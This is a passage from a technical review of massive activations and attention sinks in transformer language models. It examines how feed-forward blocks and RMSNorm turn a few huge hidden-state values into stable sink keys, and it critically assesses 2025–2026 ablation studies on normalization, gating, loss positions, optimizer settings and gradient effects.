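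This account also explains how a single super weight can matter so much. If one intermediate entry $i$ dominates the sum and its rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are parallel, then $s$ is their common direction and $\lambda_k$ is proportional to the single weight $w_{ki}$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ and nearly parallel rows in the relevant channels.

Intervention supports the claim that a few intermediate entries write the massive values. Yona and colleagues zeroed one or two such entries, called sink neurons, in each of four models to shorten the first token's hidden state. The evidence for the role of $s$ is weaker because Sun, Canziani and colleagues inferred it from weights and measured inputs. They did not test whether turning an ordinary token's hidden state towards $s$ would make it develop massive activations too.

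Other models differ in the details. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations first appear in layer 7, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes part of the growth to the normalization step just before that layer's feed-forward block. RMSNorm alone gives every token's vector the same length, but the learned scale then multiplies each channel by its own constant. In layer 7, the first token's largest values lie in channels with large constants, so its vector is much longer than the others. With a quadratic block, doubling the length of the input quadruples the output. GPT-2 seems to differ more from LLaMA2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) traces the largest jump in its first token's norm (from about 500 to 3,600) to an attention head in layer 3.

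### Why first tokens and delimiters are affected

To test whether massive activations depend on a token's position or its meaning, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share exceeded 98% in all seven models. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions, though the paper gives no count.

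Whether a model can form an attention sink on any first token depends on how it was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a model trained on texts that always began with a start marker. Removing the marker lowered its sink measure from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without the marker had a sink measure of about 65% whether or not the marker was present.

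The causal mask explains how a model can identify a first token regardless of its meaning. For that token, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue turns the hidden state towards $s$.

The map can't be the whole explanation, because later tokens' values pass through the same matrices. If every head spread its attention the same way, a later token's attention output would be an average of vectors that mostly point towards $s$, so it would also point towards $s$. Different heads must therefore attend to different tokens, so that their contributions no longer add up along $s$.

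Yona and colleagues found a more specific mechanism in LLaMA2. In the heads of the first layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so each token attends more to other tokens than to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, which marks it. After this layer, first tokens and later tokens occupy clearly separate regions, and a single entry in the next feed-forward block can distinguish them. They found this first-layer behaviour only in LLaMA2, so other models must mark the first token differently.

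They also tested the idea by repeating one word many times after a short opening. Each new copy then attends mostly to identical copies, much as a first token attends only to itself. With enough repetitions, the first attention layer's output approached its output for that word alone, and the norms of the repeated tokens approached that of the start marker. This supports the view that the model detects a token's isolation from other words, which normally occurs only at the first position. However, repeating "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks in LLaMA2.

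According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, periods and line breaks become isolated in a similar way. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's vector of learned scales, so they are longer than those of other tokens after normalization. In many early heads, periods and line breaks then attend mostly to themselves, whatever text comes before. The same linear maps that act on the first token can then turn their representations towards $s$.

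This explanation of delimiters is based on observation. It doesn't explain why LLaMA2-7B has massive activations only at the first period or line break, even though every later period starts with the same embedding, or why LLaMA2-13B has none at periods.

### Carrying the values through the middle layers

The table lists the blocks that write the massive values and those that later cancel them, with layers counted from 1.

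| Model | Layers | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | Feed-forward 2 | Feed-forward 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | Feed-forward 4 | Feed-forward 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Feed-forward 4 and 5 | Feed-forward 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Feed-forward 5 | Feed-forward 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Feed-forward 7 | Feed-forward 35 and 36 |
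| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Feed-forward 7 | Attention 40 |

The massive activations persist through the middle blocks because layers only add to the residual stream, so no intervention is needed to establish this step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the block outputs and found that the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations to the affected channels, or roughly 3 to 25 per block for an activation of 2,557. The late blocks then add values of about the same size as the massive activations, with the opposite sign.

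The paper doesn't explain why models cancel the values. One likely reason is that the model normalizes the last hidden state before predicting the next token. If the massive values were still there, the prediction after the first token would be almost the same whatever that token was.

### What RMSNorm does to the first token

The average values in LLaMA2-7B show what the attention block receives. Suppose the first token holds 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 in its two massive channels and the median value, 0.2, in each of the other 4,094. Its length is

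$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{2556.8^2 + 1507.0^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2} \approx 2{,}968$$

The ordinary channels contribute only 164 of the 8.8 million under the square root. Without the learned scale, RMSNorm multiplies every entry by $\sqrt{4096}/2968$, or about 0.0216. The massive values become 55.1 and −32.5, and each 0.2 becomes 0.004. No normalized entry can exceed 64, the square root of the number of channels, however large it was before.

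The next table shows the same calculation with the two massive values made larger or smaller. The last column gives the cosine between the new and original vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Massive values multiplied by | First massive channel | Second massive channel | Each other channel | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
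| 1 | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.004 | 1.000 |
| 1/10 | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 1/100 | 50.6 | −29.8 | 0.40 | 0.920 |
| 1/1,000 | 12.5 | −7.3 | 0.97 | 0.230 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

Doubling the massive values or cutting them to a tenth barely changes the normalized vector. In a real hidden state, some of the other channels exceed 0.2, so the vector would start to change somewhat sooner as the massive values shrink. But beyond a certain size, further growth barely changes what the attention block receives. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their training experiments, where much larger activations did not produce more sinks.

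The extra size may still help keep the vector constant from layer to layer. If the larger value were 26, a hundredth of its usual 2,557, a single middle block could add enough to nearly double it. Adding the same amount to 2,557 changes it by about 1%.

Zeroing has a much larger effect. It produces a vector nearly perpendicular to the original, so every later attention block receives a very different input for that token.

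Replacing the massive values with their mean, by contrast, was almost certain to leave attention intact. If the two values vary together by about 5.5%, RMSNorm already removes nearly all of that variation.

The calculation leaves out the learned scale, which changes the first token's direction considerably. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared normalized hidden states before and after scaling and found a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most tokens but only about 0.6 for sink tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* nevertheless argues that the first token's main direction stays the same across texts, because the scale mostly changes channels that already dominate. The two findings are compatible because each layer applies the same scale to every text, so a vector that was nearly constant across texts remains so after scaling. The true entries in LLaMA2-7B will differ from 55.1 and −32.5, but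 they should still hardly depend on the text.

Direct measurements support this constancy. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of the tokens that will carry massive activations point in different directions before those activations appear. Afterwards, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that in Qwen3-4B, once massive activations had appeared, the first token's hidden state was nearly the same across texts from different tasks. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a start marker, so these texts did not all begin with the same token. The middle layers can therefore get very little information about which token came first, even though its ordinary channels remain in the residual stream.

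Versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm give limited evidence about the role of this step. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the first token's norm in these models stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, with no jump to 3,600. This fits the idea that a hidden state with a very large norm is useful mainly because of normalization. But the paper suggests that some attention bias towards the first token may remain in these models, in which case the bias would not need such a large norm.

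### From a constant vector to a sink

A head computes the first token's key by multiplying this vector by $W_K$. Because only two entries matter, the key is very nearly a combination of two columns of the matrix:

$$k_1 \approx 55.1\, c_1 - 32.5\, c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the columns for the two massive channels. Both the columns and the coefficients are the same for every text. The key therefore hardly varies, although the head has 128 dimensions available. The logit that a later token gives to the sink, $q_t \cdot k_1/\sqrt{128}$, then depends only on that token's query and, in models that rotate queries and keys, on its distance from the sink.

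A constant key does not by itself attract attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that a head develops a sink if its queries usually lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries match the ordinary keys at least as well, and attention follows the content of the text. Both kinds of head receive the same normalized vector, so the difference must come from their learned query and key matrices. On this account, massive activations contribute by making that vector easy to distinguish from those of other tokens.

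The evidence for this last step is indirect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and illustrate it with one sink head and one ordinary head, using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but often distorts larger distances. Attention also depends on dot products, and a long key can have a larger dot product with a query than a shorter key that lies closer to it. In their training experiments, models with larger heads developed more sinks, which they take as support because a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the others. This result does not show where the queries lie. The aligned query and key entries that An and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B are more direct evidence, though they too come from an unedited model.

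Deleting the first token's early update, or skipping the experts that produce it, removed sinks from trained models. But those edits replaced nearly the whole normalized vector. They therefore support the causal chain from feed-forward block to sink as a whole, but they don't test the match between queries and a fixed key.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes a narrower edit to Qwen3-4B. From layer 7 onwards, the edit zeroes the channels with the largest learned scales in the first token's attention input. This weakened but did not remove the sink in the attention maps shown, and average accuracy on five tasks rose slightly. Zeroing the channels with the largest activations instead badly damaged performance, which fits the idea that later layers rely on those channels.

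When the edit zeroed every channel, average accuracy fell from 64.4% to 37.9%, but a model fine-tuned with the full edit reached 62.2%. Most of the accuracy therefore does not require the constant vector, if the other weights can adapt. The full edit also makes the first token's key and value zero, so the token works like the added 1 in Miller's formula. The paper does not report how attention changed in the fully edited models.

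Some sinks may not depend on massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces sinks to the layer that creates massive activations, but it also mentions a sink in that layer's attention block. That block runs before the feed-forward block writes the massive values, so this sink must rely on some other feature of the first token's hidden state. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main reason attention concentrates on sink tokens.

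## Trained models in which only one of the two phenomena appears (March 2026)

The normalization account explains how a standard model turns massive activations into sinks, but a model with a different design might form sinks another way. In the same March 2026 study, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a baseline language model and 40 variants from scratch. They varied the normalization, the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks, the optimizer settings and the positions in a text at which the model had to make predictions. Some variants kept their sinks while their largest activations shrank, and others had much larger activations but few sinks. They conclude that massive activations are causally independent of sinks and the two occur together mainly because of the pre-norm design. The same conclusion appears in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and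 Attention Sinks*.

### The baseline model

The baseline has the same dimensions as LLaMA2-7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, 4,096 channels and 128 dimensions per head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report training it on 100 billion tokens of web text, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which comes to 10 billion, so one of the figures must be wrong. The model reached a perplexity of 10.1 and a sink rate of 46.0%, and its largest activation was 3,818. To calculate the sink rate, they use the usual threshold of 0.3 but count a head if any token in the first half of the text exceeds it, so the sink need not be at the first token.

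At a rate of 46.0%, about 471 of the 1,024 heads have a sink. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 92% of the heads of the fully trained LLaMA2-7B, so the baseline was probably still forming its sinks when training stopped. Training on 200 billion tokens raised the rate to 63.3%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase in models with about one billion parameters, from 36% after 20 billion tokens to 77% after 100 billion.

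Sun, Canziani and colleagues report one result for each variant, without repeated runs. Sink rates can vary widely at this stage of training. Peng and colleagues' baselines had rates of 54%, 68% and 33% with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0005. A difference of a few percentage points between two of the 7B models therefore means little, but a fall from 46% to 1% is hard to explain by such variation.

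### Sinks with much smaller activations

Three changes to the normalization greatly reduced the largest activation and left many sinks in place.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization applies RMSNorm to a block's output as well as its input:

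$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))\big)$$

With 4,096 channels, RMSNorm returns a vector of length 64 before the learned scale is applied. Without that scale, a block could add at most 64 to any channel, so a value of 520 would take at least nine blocks to build. But a learned scale of 8 in one channel would let a single block add up to 512. Normalizing block outputs therefore makes extreme values harder to produce but does not rule them out. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Google's Gemma-2 models, which also normalize block outputs.

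The query-key variant still normalizes each block's output, but at the input it normalizes only for the queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer from the drop to 92 that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. The comparison does not establish this purpose, because the variant may also change what the rest of the model receives. If the value vectors and feed-forward blocks now receive the hidden state at full size, a huge channel would dominate them too, and training would favor keeping it small whatever its purpose.

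Dynamic Tanh, which Owen and colleagues had tried in a smaller model, drops RMSNorm and treats each channel $k$ separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h)_k = \gamma_k \tanh(\alpha h_k) + \beta_k$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the tanh of a channel holding 6 is already 0.995, so raising that channel to 3,818 would increase its effect by only 0.5%. Nor would it shrink the other channels, as it does under RMSNorm. A huge value can't produce the nearly constant vector on which the normalization account relies, and training gains little by growing one.

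#### Whether 520 and 153 are still massive

Of the three reduced values, only 92 falls below the cutoff of 100 in Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition. The definition also requires a value to be at least about 1,000 times the median. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report the median, so it is unclear whether 520 and 153 qualify. The value 520 would qualify if the median were 0.52 or lower, and 153 would if it were about 0.15 or lower.

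If both models had LLaMA2-7B's median of 0.2, the sandwich model would still have massive activations, with a maximum 2,600 times the median, and the Dynamic Tanh model would be a borderline case at 765 times. But changing the normalization can also change the median. Owen and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh model had a median of 1.8, and a maximum of 153 would be only 85 times that. The claim that Dynamic Tanh prevents massive activations entirely is therefore plausible, but the maximum alone does not establish it.

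McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, show why a study should report both the size of the largest activation and its ratio to the median. In a model with 51 million parameters, the ratio kept rising, to about 400, after the largest activation had begun to shrink, because the median fell faster. They also note that the cutoff of 100 does not suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

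#### How these models form their sinks

Activations that don't meet the definition could still work as the normalization account describes. Suppose one channel of the first token holds 520 and the other 4,095 each hold 0.2. The large channel then accounts for 99.9% of the squared length, so RMSNorm produces almost the same vector for every text. A value of 92 would account for 98%. If the other channels each held 1 instead, the shares would be 98.5% for 520 and 67% for 92.

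The same reasoning applies to the query-key variant, because normalizing a key also removes its size and keeps its direction. Both sandwich models could therefore be using the standard mechanism with smaller activations. They show that sinks do not need activations in the thousands, but not that sinks can form without one channel standing out.

The Dynamic Tanh model is stronger evidence because it has no step that divides a vector by its length. It also had the highest sink rate of the four. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer from its attention patterns that it still uses the first token as a stable reference point through "alternative strategies", which they do not identify. For example, the first token might differ from the others by moderate amounts in many channels.

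Peng and colleagues provide a case in which the distinguishing feature is known, because they built it in. Their method, force-sink masking, reserves a fixed set of $k$ channels for the first token and gives all other tokens the rest. Before each normalization, it applies

$$h_1 \leftarrow m \odot h_1, \qquad h_t \leftarrow (1-m) \odot h_t \quad \text{for } t > 1$$

where $m$ holds a 1 for each reserved channel and a 0 for every other. The first token and the later ones never use the same channel, so the key matrices can easily tell them apart.

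At the three learning rates, models with this mask reached sink rates of 71%, 75% and 76%, higher than the baseline each time. Peng and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, the mask suppressed extreme values most effectively. The mask gives the first token the kind of sparse vector that massive activations produce in a standard model. If $k$ were 32 in a model with 2,048 channels, RMSNorm would give the reserved channels a typical size of $\sqrt{2048/32}$, or 8, and every other channel would be exactly zero. So a sink can form when the first token has a distinctive direction, even if no value in its hidden state is very large.

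Whether extreme values appear can also depend on where one measures. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with post-norm, which normalizes the hidden state after adding each block's output and so keeps large values from accumulating across blocks. Its sink rate was 13.54%, versus 18.18% for the standard design. They still found massive activations, but only in the hidden state just before each normalization step. A block in a sandwich model could likewise compute extreme values that its output normalization then scales down, so they would not show up in the hidden state's largest value.

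### Large activations with few sinks

The evidence for the opposite separation comes from changing which predictions count toward the training loss. A language model normally learns to predict every token in a text, including the early ones, for which it has little context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the loss only over a chosen range of positions, so the model still read the earlier tokens but was not trained on its predictions there.

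| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The models trained on positions 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 each learn from about 4,096 predictions per text, as many as the baseline, so fewer predictions per text cannot explain their low sink rates. The model trained on positions 1,024 to 5,120 has sinks in about 82 heads, whereas the one trained on positions 2,048 to 4,096 has them in only about 12. This last model comes closest to having large activations without sinks, although its largest activation is much smaller than 42,365.

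Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. In their models, as in earlier work, heads with sinks give most of their other attention to nearby tokens. Such a head can put its remaining attention on the first token instead of spreading it over distant text that does not help. The first token suits this purpose at any text length because it is always available. When training includes only predictions with a long context, the heads learn to use that context, and sinks are less useful.

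The data fit this account, but it leaves a puzzle. A model trained only from position 1,024 onward has more distant text to ignore at every scored prediction than a model trained on 256 positions. If heads use sinks to ignore such text, the first model should rely on sinks at least as much as the second. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks protect hidden states from mixing too much in long contexts, and *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together limit mixing. Both views suggest that the models trained on late positions should have strong sinks.

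#### Where the largest values occur

These models do not refute the claim that a massive activation is enough to create a sink unless the huge value occurs at a token that could have become one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report the maximum over all tokens, but not which token or channel it occurs in. If the value of 42,365 occurs at the first token and later tokens attend little to that token, a massive activation is clearly not enough to create a sink. If it occurs at a token near the end of a text, few tokens could have attended to that token.

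Massive activations could also occur at several tokens, as they did in Gu and colleagues' texts of one repeated token, which had no sink. That would lower the measured sink rate here without contradicting the normalization account. If four such tokens shared all of a head's attention equally, each would receive 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, so none would count as a sink even though the head attended only to tokens with massive activations.

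The evaluation texts may also have been too short. The appendix says the sink rate was always computed over 64 tokens, but it also describes texts matched to each model's context length. If the models trained on late positions were tested on 64 tokens, every query came from a position where they had never been trained to predict. Heads might behave differently there than at position 3,000, where the models were trained to predict. Measuring attention from queries at positions 1,024 onward, and recording where the largest value falls, would show whether these models lack sinks at the positions where they learned to predict.

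The lack of a loss at early positions might also explain why the activations grew so large. In these models, the hidden state at position 1 only has to be useful to later tokens, whereas in a standard model it must also predict the second token. This could remove some of the pressure to limit extreme values. However, this explanation does not account for why the model trained on positions 2,048 to 4,096 reached only 7,193, and no experiment in the study tests it.

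### Changes that reduced both phenomena

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the gates that Qiu and colleagues had added to attention in 2025. A conditional gate depends on the current hidden state, so it can open for one token and close for another. An unconditional gate is a learned constant. Of the other two versions, one depends only on the token's position and the other only on its original embedding, neither of which changes with the rest of the text.

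| Gate | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Conditional, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Conditional, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Constant, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Constant, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Constant, one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
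| Based on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Based on token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The results support the idea that a sink acts as a gate, letting a head reduce its output for some tokens and not others. A constant gate cannot replace this ability, but a conditional gate can if each head has its own. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say that these gates eliminate sinks entirely, but at a sink rate of 4.5%, about 46 heads still have one.

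The gate shared by all heads reduced the largest activation twelvefold, almost as much as the separate gates did, but about two thirds of the sinks remained. The number of heads that use a sink is therefore not enough to explain why a model develops massive activations. The constant gates also roughly halved the largest activation while hardly affecting the sink rate.

Smaller heads reduced both phenomena as well, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues had predicted the fall in sinks from their normalization account.

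| Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 32 | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 | 128 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

Reducing 32 heads from 128 dimensions to 8 also makes the attention block 16 times smaller, which helps explain the poor perplexity of 11.3. The model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions avoids this reduction because it has the same total number of dimensions as the baseline. Its sink rate was still low, but its largest activation was four times that of the model with 32 heads of 8 dimensions.

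With 512 heads in each of 32 layers, 11.0% comes to about 1,800 heads with a sink, almost four times as many as in the baseline. Each small head is less likely to form a sink, as predicted, but the model has more sinks in total. Because the rate fell while the count rose, this comparison provides little evidence on whether fewer sinks lead to smaller activations.

### Feed-forward blocks and training settings

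Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether massive activations require the approximately quadratic feed-forward block used in LLaMA2-7B by replacing it in three ways. One model used the older block with a single projection and a GELU nonlinearity, another used one linear layer, and a third replaced the feed-forward blocks with more attention layers.

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
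|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Large activations appeared in every model, so the quadratic block can create them but is not required. The standard and GELU blocks produced them mostly in a single step, while the other two designs built them up over many layers. All three replacements had more sinks than the baseline, including the two whose largest activations were about a sixth the size of the baseline's.

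Changing the optimizer settings also separated the size of the activations from the number of sinks, though not in every case.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice the training data | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Learning rate divided by four | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
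| Learning rate doubled | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate multiplied by four | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

Turning off weight decay more than tripled the largest activation and lowered the sink rate. Doubling the training data reduced the largest activation and raised the sink rate. These results fit the normalization account, in which activation growth beyond a certain point adds little to a sink.

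In their small models, McClendon and colleagues found that the largest activation rose to a peak during training and then declined. The peak size was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. With no weight decay, they saw no peak before training ended.

They explain the peak as a balance between two forces on the weights that write the activation. If the optimizer's push falls as $c/m$ when the activation has size $m$, while the pull of weight decay grows as $\lambda m$, the two are equal when

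$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

McClendon and colleagues inferred the $c/m$ term from the same experiments that gave the square-root rule, so the rule is not independent evidence for the explanation. But the effect of removing weight decay at 7 billion parameters agrees with theirs, and suggests that the size of a massive activation depends partly on how the optimizer regulates weights, regardless of how many heads use a sink.

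Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude more generally that the size of the largest activation varies largely independently of the sink rate. Their learning-rate results do not support this, because the two rose and fell together across the five rates they tried, with a correlation of 0.97. How far each model got in training may have affected both, without either causing the other. Overall, though, the two phenomena are partially separable.

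They also suggest that a high sink rate indicates healthy training, and the evidence for that is mixed too. The model with a constant learning rate had more sinks than the baseline but worse perplexity, and the GELU model had many more sinks at the same perplexity. Of Peng and colleagues' three baselines, the one with the lowest sink rate (33%) had the best average accuracy on five tasks (54.0%). Their models with gated attention had almost no sinks and performed about as well as those with force-sink masking.

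### Causal independence and standard models

The Dynamic Tanh and query-key models are strong evidence against the claim that massive activations cause sinks, if that means no transformer can have sinks without them. Force-sink masking adds an independent example. If the claim instead means that a massive activation always produces sinks in many heads, the models trained on late positions count against it, though there are doubts about where their largest values occur. The results therefore suggest that each phenomenon can appear without the other in some designs, with stronger evidence for sinks without massive activations than for the reverse.

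Both results are compatible with massive activations having a role in standard models, because a newly trained model can learn another way to recognize its first token. LLaMA3-8B, whose weights are already fixed, cannot make that adjustment during a forward pass. Its sinks disappeared when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the early update to its first token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not set the largest values to zero in their own trained baseline and sandwich models. Doing so would test whether both models depend on the same mechanism at different sizes. If sinks vanished in both, a value of 520 in the sandwich model would be serving the same purpose as one of 3,818 in the baseline. If sinks survived only in the sandwich model, it must have learned another way to identify the first token.

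The link between the two phenomena can be causal even if it is a by-product of the architecture. Pre-norm allows large values to accumulate and normalization to turn them into a stable key, which explains how the two can become linked. A standard model may not need massive activations in principle but still rely on them in practice, because training reached that solution first.

These experiments also do not settle whether sinks lead a standard model to develop massive activations during training. The conditional gates reduced both, which would be expected if heads that no longer use a sink also stop promoting large values, but a gate changes both the forward pass and the gradients. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these effects with V-scale, which weakens the gradients through the value vectors and suppresses massive activations while the sinks persist.

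## The case that sinks, or a shared cause, produce massive activations during training (2026)

Massive activations a tenth as large would give the first token a stable key almost as well, because RMSNorm removes the extra size before any block receives the hidden state. Chen and colleagues therefore ask why training makes these values so extreme. Zeroing and deletion change a hidden state's direction as well as its size, so they study the backward pass instead, where size matters even though the next block never receives it.

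### How a sink concentrates gradients

The gradient at the first token's value vector is the sum of later tokens' gradients, each weighted by that token's attention to the first. Suppose each of 1,000 later tokens puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the other tokens it can attend to. If all their gradients were the same vector, the first token's total would be 800 times that vector and the second token's about 1.5 times, a ratio of roughly 530. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the first token's total would be about 25 times as long as a single gradient ($0.8\sqrt{1000}$) and the second token's about a quarter as long, a ratio of roughly 100.

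Chen and colleagues prove a general version that covers both cases. Suppose each later token's gradient $g_t$ consists of a shared part $\mu$ and a part that varies around it, whose average squared length is at most $\sigma^2$. For fixed attention weights, the gradient $G_1$ at the first token's value vector satisfies

$$M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\lVert G_1\rVert^2 \;\le\; M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 S + \rho\,(M^2 - S)$$

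where $M$ is the total attention the first token receives, $S$ is the sum of the squares of those attention weights, and $\rho$ limits how strongly the varying parts resemble each other. In the example, $M$ is 800 and $S$ is 640. The lower bound guarantees a large gradient only if the shared part is not zero, and how large that part is has to be measured.

They measured the gradient at the normalized input to each attention block, which combines the contributions from all heads. In most models, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times as long as the average for the next 31 tokens. This held in models they trained themselves and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. For the four published models, they computed gradients on the finished weights, so these may differ from the gradients during training.

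Most of the excess came through the value vectors, some through the keys and none through the queries.

### How a larger activation weakens the gradient

On its way back to earlier layers, the gradient passes through RMSNorm. If $\tilde g$ is the gradient at the normalized hidden state, the gradient at the original hidden state $h$ is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)\tilde g$$

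leaving out the learned scale. The first factor divides the gradient by the typical size of an entry in $h$. The bracket removes the part of the gradient that points along $h$, since lengthening $h$ does not change the normalized vector. With the average values from LLaMA2-7B, the first token has a length of 2,968, and RMSNorm multiplies its gradient by 64/2,968, or about 0.02. For a token with 0.2 in every channel, the factor is 5. The massive activations would therefore weaken the first token's gradient about 230-fold relative to that token's, enough to offset most of the concentration in the example.

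Chen and colleagues measured this kind of offset. When the first token had massive activations, the gradient grew sharply as it passed back through the attention block, and RMSNorm then shrank it. The gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across the block. They conclude that massive activations keep gradients stable.

The measurements show that massive activations shrink gradients, but not that training produces them for that reason. RMSNorm's formula guarantees that a long hidden state shrinks gradients, whatever made it long. Training lowers the loss, and shrinking gradients does not by itself do that. The bracketed term in the formula also removes any gradient through that block that would directly lengthen the hidden state.

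Growth could still occur indirectly. A vector of length 100 that moves 10 units sideways ends up with a length of about 100.5, so large sideways steps gradually lengthen it. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work on a related effect, in which updates lengthen a weight vector until weight decay balances them. They caution that the weights that write massive activations only partly meet the conditions for this effect.

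#### Total length and single channels

The gradient account predicts a long hidden state, but not that a few massive activations will make up most of its length. A length of 2,968 spread evenly over 4,096 channels would weaken gradients just as much, with about 46 in each channel, well below the cutoff of 100. Something else must explain why one or two channels account for nearly all the length in LLaMA2-7B. The optimizer is one candidate, since Kaul and colleagues found that it affects which channels grow.

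McClendon and colleagues tested the role of total length in their 51-million-parameter model by removing large channels one at a time and measuring the first token's gradient. The gradient was almost exactly inversely proportional to the typical size of the remaining entries. The largest channel accounted for only about 5% of the typical size, and removing it had no special effect. This model therefore differs from LLaMA2-7B, where two channels dominate.

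They also changed the size of these channels and trained for a few hundred more steps. When they set the weights that write the largest channel to zero, training rebuilt the channel. When they doubled those weights during the phase in which activations were declining, training shrank the channel again, removing 73% of the excess length in the hidden state. Training removed almost the same share, 71%, when they instead enlarged the top 16 channels together by an amount that lengthened the hidden state equally.

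Training therefore seems to respond to the hidden state's total length, as the gradient account requires. But Chen and colleagues' theory gives only a length sufficient to keep the gradient below a chosen level. It does not explain why training would shorten a hidden state that is longer than that.

### V-scale

If sinks lead to massive activations through concentrated gradients, then weakening those gradients in some other way should make the activations smaller and leave the sinks in place. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a step called V-scale to each head. It replaces every value vector $v$ with

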